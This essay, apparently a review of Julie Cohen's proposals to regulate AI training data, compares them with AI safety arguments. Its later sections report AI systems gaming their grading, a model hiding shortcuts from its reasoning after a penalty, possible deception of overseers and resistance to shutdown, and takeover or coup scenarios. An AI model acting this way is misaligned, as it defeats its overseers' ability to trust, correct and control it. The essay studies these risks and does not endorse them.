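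Cohen slightly overstates the contrast. Many state utility commissions also review which power plants a company plans to build, though she allows for some of this by describing only the model's "baseline". K. Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout have proposed banning advertising targeted on the basis of people's behaviour, as a form of public utility regulation. Cohen likes the idea but points out that platforms could still collect records of what people do, and that the ban would affect training data only indirectly.

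### Rules for training data

Cohen would therefore regulate the datasets themselves, starting with disclosure. She notes that even Meta, which has argued for making AI models open, keeps its training data secret. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed a disclosure format called *Datasheets for Datasets*, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. They meant it to help detect bias, but Cohen thinks it could easily be adapted to other purposes. She wants disclosure to be compulsory because regulators of financial markets have trusted companies and outside auditors to provide it, with bad results. She answers the objection that this would expose private information by saying that a developer could reveal where its data came from and how it organized them without publishing all the contents.

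Her boldest proposal borrows from the regulation of dangerous chemicals. When regulators find a chemical hazardous in any amount, they start removing it at the factory. Cohen would similarly keep three kinds of data out of the training supply: behavioural data about what engages people online, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated inauthentic activity, such as secret influence campaigns that use networks of automated accounts. Regulators would also supervise and require records of the use of synthetic data, which developers generate artificially, often with AI models. Such data tend to repeat the patterns already in a dataset. Some researchers have found that models trained on them eventually produce nonsense, though Cohen acknowledges that others dispute how serious the risk is.

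Cohen does not explain whether the limit on engagement data covers only the records of clicks and views or also the posts, and the choice would make an enormous difference to developers. A rule that covered only the records would leave in the training data the posts through which, by her own account, the records mostly affect a model. A rule that also covered the posts would exclude a large part of social media.

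The comparison with chemicals also assumes that somebody has found the substance harmful. Toxicologists can test a chemical at different doses. Cohen has a plausible mechanism and some examples, but nobody has established that engagement data harm a model in any amount, or that cleaner data would make models safe.

Her next proposals concern the size of datasets and AI's energy use. She expects the costs of disclosure and of keeping forbidden data out to work like a tax, but she does not think this would be enough. She argues that the federal government should also fund research into training on small, carefully chosen datasets and into methods that need less computing. It should refuse to buy systems that would make it dependent on badly built or wasteful datasets. She doubts that higher prices and fines would reduce consumption, because very rich companies can pay them. Bitcoin miners escaped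 limits on energy use by moving across borders or hijacking other people's computers. Cohen concludes that successful policies will probably need "oligarch-sized sticks", but does not specify how severe these should be or who would impose them.

The last proposals are closer to a research programme. Following Viljoen, Cohen suggests that public bodies could maintain their own datasets, and that libraries offer a long-tested example of organizing information for the public. She wants researchers to work out what standards such datasets should meet, apart from rules about content, and to study how to protect democratic information systems from authoritarian attacks.

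That concern with content is sensible, since a state can regulate AI through its data. The Chinese government already encourages developers to train on datasets that agree with "core socialist values". Cohen cites a side effect that Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts identified. Models trained without forbidden speech may fail to recognize it, so for some purposes Chinese developers have to import Western data. To avoid this kind of censorship, Cohen insists on separating the quality of data from control over opinions. Her three categories help because they depend on how material was produced and spread, whatever views it expresses. But this also means that if a man posts a conspiracy theory sincerely, without payment or fake accounts, at least two of her three limits would let a developer train on it.

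American courts might still object. Cohen criticizes how technology companies and their lawyers use the First Amendment, which she compares to a secular theology. She argues that the amendment, properly understood, should not seriously obstruct economic regulation of how datasets direct social and commercial activity. She then sets the question aside to keep it from dominating the discussion. That is reasonable in an exploratory article, but a legislator's lawyers would raise the question early, particularly about a rule that singles out paid promotion. Disclosure could also lead to claims for compensation over trade secrets if Kapczynski is right about encasement.

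Cohen also does not specify how large a dataset must be before the rules apply, or how much promotional material a developer may leave in by accident. She thinks regulators need new powers to monitor companies, and cites papers she has co-written on the subject, but she does not name an agency to enforce the rules or estimate what the rules would cost.

Cohen argued in 2025 that corporate law gives the owners much of their personal power. If so, a legislature could restrict shares with extra votes or make executives personally liable more often. Surprisingly, she recommends neither measure in that article's conclusion or in her 2026 proposals. Most of the 2026 proposals depend on federal regulation, grants and purchasing, although she had just argued that ordinary economic regulation hardly touches the owners. She does recognize in 2026 that any workable system will have to deal with their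 power.

Cohen has a reply to most of this criticism. Before listing her proposals, she warns that she means to "open a Pandora's Box" of regulatory options, not to tie up loose ends. Judging such a list as a draft law would be unfair, and Aufderheide's complaint about vagueness, though right about the book, is only partly right now. The proposals are also at very different stages. A legislature could start drafting a disclosure rule from the existing datasheets, but the limits on engagement data would first need a clear definition, and then experiments to test whether models trained without such data behave better.

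## Does she neglect the risks that AI safety researchers stress?

If models trained without engagement data invented fewer facts and wrote less hate speech in those experiments, many AI safety researchers would welcome the result but still think that Cohen had missed the main danger. They worry most about what very capable systems may try to do.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a strong version of the safety researchers' case. AI companies are building agents, systems that plan and act on their own to reach a goal. Developers cannot simply write the goal into such a system, so they reward some kinds of behaviour during training, and the system may learn an unintended aim that still earns the reward. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one might deceive its overseers or resist being switched off, because either could help it reach its aim,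 and people might never regain control.

Cohen engages with few AI safety researchers, and none appears to have answered her by name, so the dispute is more a difference between two positions than a direct exchange.

### Doom, longtermism and the race for AGI

In the 2025 article, Cohen discusses the safety case in a two-sentence parenthesis. She calls it "doomerism", a school of thought that gives more weight to the probability that AI "will kill us all". She adds that entrepreneurs of this school want to speed up research on both AI and "safety", a word she puts in quotation marks. Her footnote cites the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration from 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It also cites an essay arguing that estimates of such risks are too unreliable to guide policy.

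Cohen is right about some of the entrepreneurs. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement and kept developing AI. But other people who fear a catastrophe want development to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, would make catastrophe more likely. It recommends international cooperation instead. Cohen mentions only the entrepreneurs' prescription, so she leaves out the people in this school who agree with her most.

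She says more about longtermism, which she describes as the extreme version of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. She complains that longtermism excuses huge fortunes as a means to later benefits and favours untested schemes over food or housing for people alive now. Somebody who expects AGI to solve climate change can also conclude that climate regulation is unnecessary.

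Some technology owners reason this way, but Cohen applies the label too broadly. She gives Marc Andreessen a central part in developing longtermist ideology and treats his manifestos as canonical texts. But preventing existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, is a central aim for many longtermists, and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" among the names for what he called a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. Cohen acknowledges a disagreement within longtermism, but she mostly groups people who would speed up AI for the sake of the future with people who would slow it down for the same reason.

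Cohen also sets aside whether AGI is technically possible. This is sensible for her purposes, because the attempt to build it already redirects money, computing power and scientific careers, even if it fails. Safety researchers' argument depends much more on whether the attempt succeeds. Cohen interprets the race for AGI as "a bid to displace messy humans and their inconvenient moral and ethical commitments" from the places where people make important decisions, such as schools, legislatures and courts. In her account, control passes from many people to a few owners, while safety researchers fear that the owners could lose control too.

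### Alignment as cleaning up

Cohen discusses alignment at more length in the 2026 article. She uses the term mainly for fine-tuning (further training to improve a model's output) and other adjustments made after developers have assembled the data. She compares this work to content moderation on social media, where platforms remove harmful posts but don't change the systems that encouraged people to write and share them. She writes that alignment means spending enormous effort on "training the garbage out of the model" rather than on how the garbage got there.

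She has a "very strong suspicion" that at least some leading developers and investors find loud debate about models and risks useful, because it draws attention away from their data. She mostly leaves the question of their motives to the 2025 article. When she discusses open-source AI, in which a developer publishes the model for anyone to use, she mentions only in parentheses the objection that publication could magnify AI's dangers. The footnote cites a paper on whether such models could help people obtain pandemic viruses. She then returns to the secrecy of training data.

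Cohen does concede that some of the enthusiasm for alignment is "undoubtedly genuine", and that fine-tuning would have an important role in any working system of accountability. She also calls standards for assessing the risks of generative AI "a very good idea". Many safety researchers share her doubts about current risk assessment. She argues that companies have reasons to play down long-term risks, and that leaving the tests to them or to outside firms creates further bad incentives. Methods based on past events also underestimate rare disasters, and she counts harm from powerful generative AI among these. She writes that AGI built on present data might cure diseases, but might also recommend "selective population culling".

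For most of this article, it is fairer to say that Cohen reframes these risks than that she neglects them. She takes grave harm seriously and looks for its origin in the data. But her reframing depends on a narrow meaning of "misalignment". She uses the word for output that is amoral or antisocial by prevailing values, while safety researchers use it for any mismatch between what developers intend and what a system pursues. Both definitions cover a model that recommends culling the population, but only the researchers' definition covers one that secretly cheats on a test while writing courteous prose. Cohen's substitute term, "sociopathy", would describe the second model rather well, but she does not discuss such cases, and here the charge of neglect is justified.

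### Bad data or bad rewards?

*"Sock puppets": the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that month that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry behind his warning is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Christiano's forecast is an expert's judgment and proves little by itself, but the mechanism can be tested.

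Google described a small example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

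This concealment is hard to blame on Facebook, since the penalty encouraged the model to hide its shortcuts. A defender of Cohen could say that the model learned about shortcuts from human writing, which is probably true. But cleaner data would not help much, because almost any useful collection of text describes people cutting corners.

Rewards may also explain why models invent some facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that a model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. The usual tests make this worse because they give a point for a lucky guess but zero for admitting ignorance, the same as for a wrong answer. Cohen comes close to this point when she mentions models trained to give confident-sounding answers. But her remedies, including the limits on three kinds of training data, do not directly address what developers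 reward.

Other evidence supports her emphasis on data but makes her remedy look harder. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave a model further training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The bad data affected much more than the model's code, since the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans when asked about unrelated subjects. But insecure code need not come from engagement records, paid promotion or influence campaigns, so a developer could obey all of Cohen's limits and still cause the problem.

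Her account would probably need little change to cover the rewards developers use to train AI models. A platform that wants satisfied users but measures clicks gets content that attracts clicks, and a developer that wants helpful models but measures scores may likewise get models that are good at scoring. Both companies, under commercial pressure, have chosen a convenient substitute for what people want. Cohen has described this mistake in detail for platforms, but she has not extended the analysis to how developers train their models.

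### Bigger models and invented facts

Cohen also predicts the "looming failure" of attempts to reach AGI by brute force using behavioural data, though she qualifies this with "arguably".

This prediction looks poor if it means that progress would stall. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

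Cohen could reply that she predicted that one method would fail. Developers now also let models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no more Reddit posts. If much of the progress came from such practice, she was right that behavioural data would not be enough. But she suggested that the alternative might be better-organized data and a different kind of human involvement. Automatic checking often needs less human involvement, and it makes the rewards used in training matter more.

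Her second prediction has to be tested with different evidence, because a model can become more capable without becoming reliable. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half the tasks of that length, and a software test does not measure how often it invents a legal citation.

OpenAI's own measurements from 2025 show both increases and decreases in factual errors. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports that o3 invented answers to 33 per cent of questions in a test about people, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, because it attempted more questions. *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reports that GPT-5, when reasoning and with web search, was about 80 per cent less likely than o3 to make a factual error in response to typical users' requests.

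Cohen expected results like o3's, while enthusiasts expected results like GPT-5's. The two results come from different tests, and search can correct errors that the model alone would make. Neither result shows the error rate of the much stronger models of 2026. OpenAI also did not compare models that differed only in size or in the quality of their training data, which a test of her prediction would require. Her claim about the faults therefore remains unsettled, though the METR results count against her pessimism about capability.

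### Who would lose control?

The two sides come closest on concentrated power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control without a sudden takeover by a scheming AI. Governments serve people's interests partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI gradually does the work, this dependence weakens, and so does the influence it gives people beyond their votes. Richer companies can then affect politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

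Much of this resembles Cohen's 2025 article. She describes automated systems removing human judgment from policing and public administration, and fears that AI agents will take over the federal government's remaining work. She also shares the concern that people will find it harder to resist later.

Cohen differs from Kulveit and colleagues over what happens to ordinary people. In the future Cohen describes, a few owners rule, and everyone else does low-level digital work "to keep the data flowing and the models running". That would be miserable, but the owners would still need these workers, who could go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when nobody needs the workers. Cohen's decision to set aside the question of technical success weakens her argument here, because highly capable AI would give her oligarchs an independence from ordinary people that earlier rulers lacked.

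*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make it easier to seize a country. Anyone attempting this has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but a leader with enough capable and loyal AI systems could do without them. The paper includes the heads of AI companies among the possible culprits. Both Cohen's account and the paper's imply that a founder is dangerous if shareholders cannot outvote him and he controls systems that will not disobey him. This case also shows that "alignment" is ambiguous, since a system may be perfectly aligned with an owner who intends to seize power.

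### Safety as an argument against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops a suspicion similar to Cohen's about talk of risk in more detail, though it does not draw on her work. It examines how companies can use safety techniques to influence the law. The legal scholar Tim Wu distinguishes between using technology to avoid existing rules and trying to change the rules, chiefly through lobbying. Starting from this distinction, Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can help companies lobby.

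Their best example concerns evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework promising certain safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of capability. The companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies emphasize how new the science is. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, Anthropic called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more respectable, while legislators can put off binding rules.

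The two claims are compatible, because a test may be good enough for a company's own decisions but too crude to write into a statute. They are also convenient for the company. Yew and Judge point out that AI firms help fund much of the outside research, and that Britain's government testing institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them.

They make a similar argument about alignment. Some developers use AI models to supervise other models. This can make human oversight seem unnecessary and hide the people whose labour the systems depend on. If the automated supervision fails, it may also be harder to decide who is liable.

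Safety researchers have a good reply, partly drawn from the paper itself. Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques are necessarily ineffective, and Judge works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. The paper also cites Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, technical researchers who have compared demands for more evidence before regulation to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The misuse of safety language therefore worries people in the field as well as its critics.

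The fight over SB 1047 is also part of the reply, because its supporters used the fear of catastrophe to argue for binding law, while much of the industry opposed the bill. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it, and it would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

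A broader charge is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs and assesses this argument. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of it in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. These experiments measured public opinion, however, while Cohen's suspicion concerns companies and the officials they lobby. A legislative committee has limited time, and a company may well prefer that it discuss hypothetical bioweapons rather than where the company's data came from.

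Safety researchers can answer that a committee should ask both how a model was trained and how it behaves. The disclosure Cohen wants might show that a developer trained its model on propaganda, but it would not show whether the finished model hides its shortcuts. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, and a law could require both disclosure and testing.
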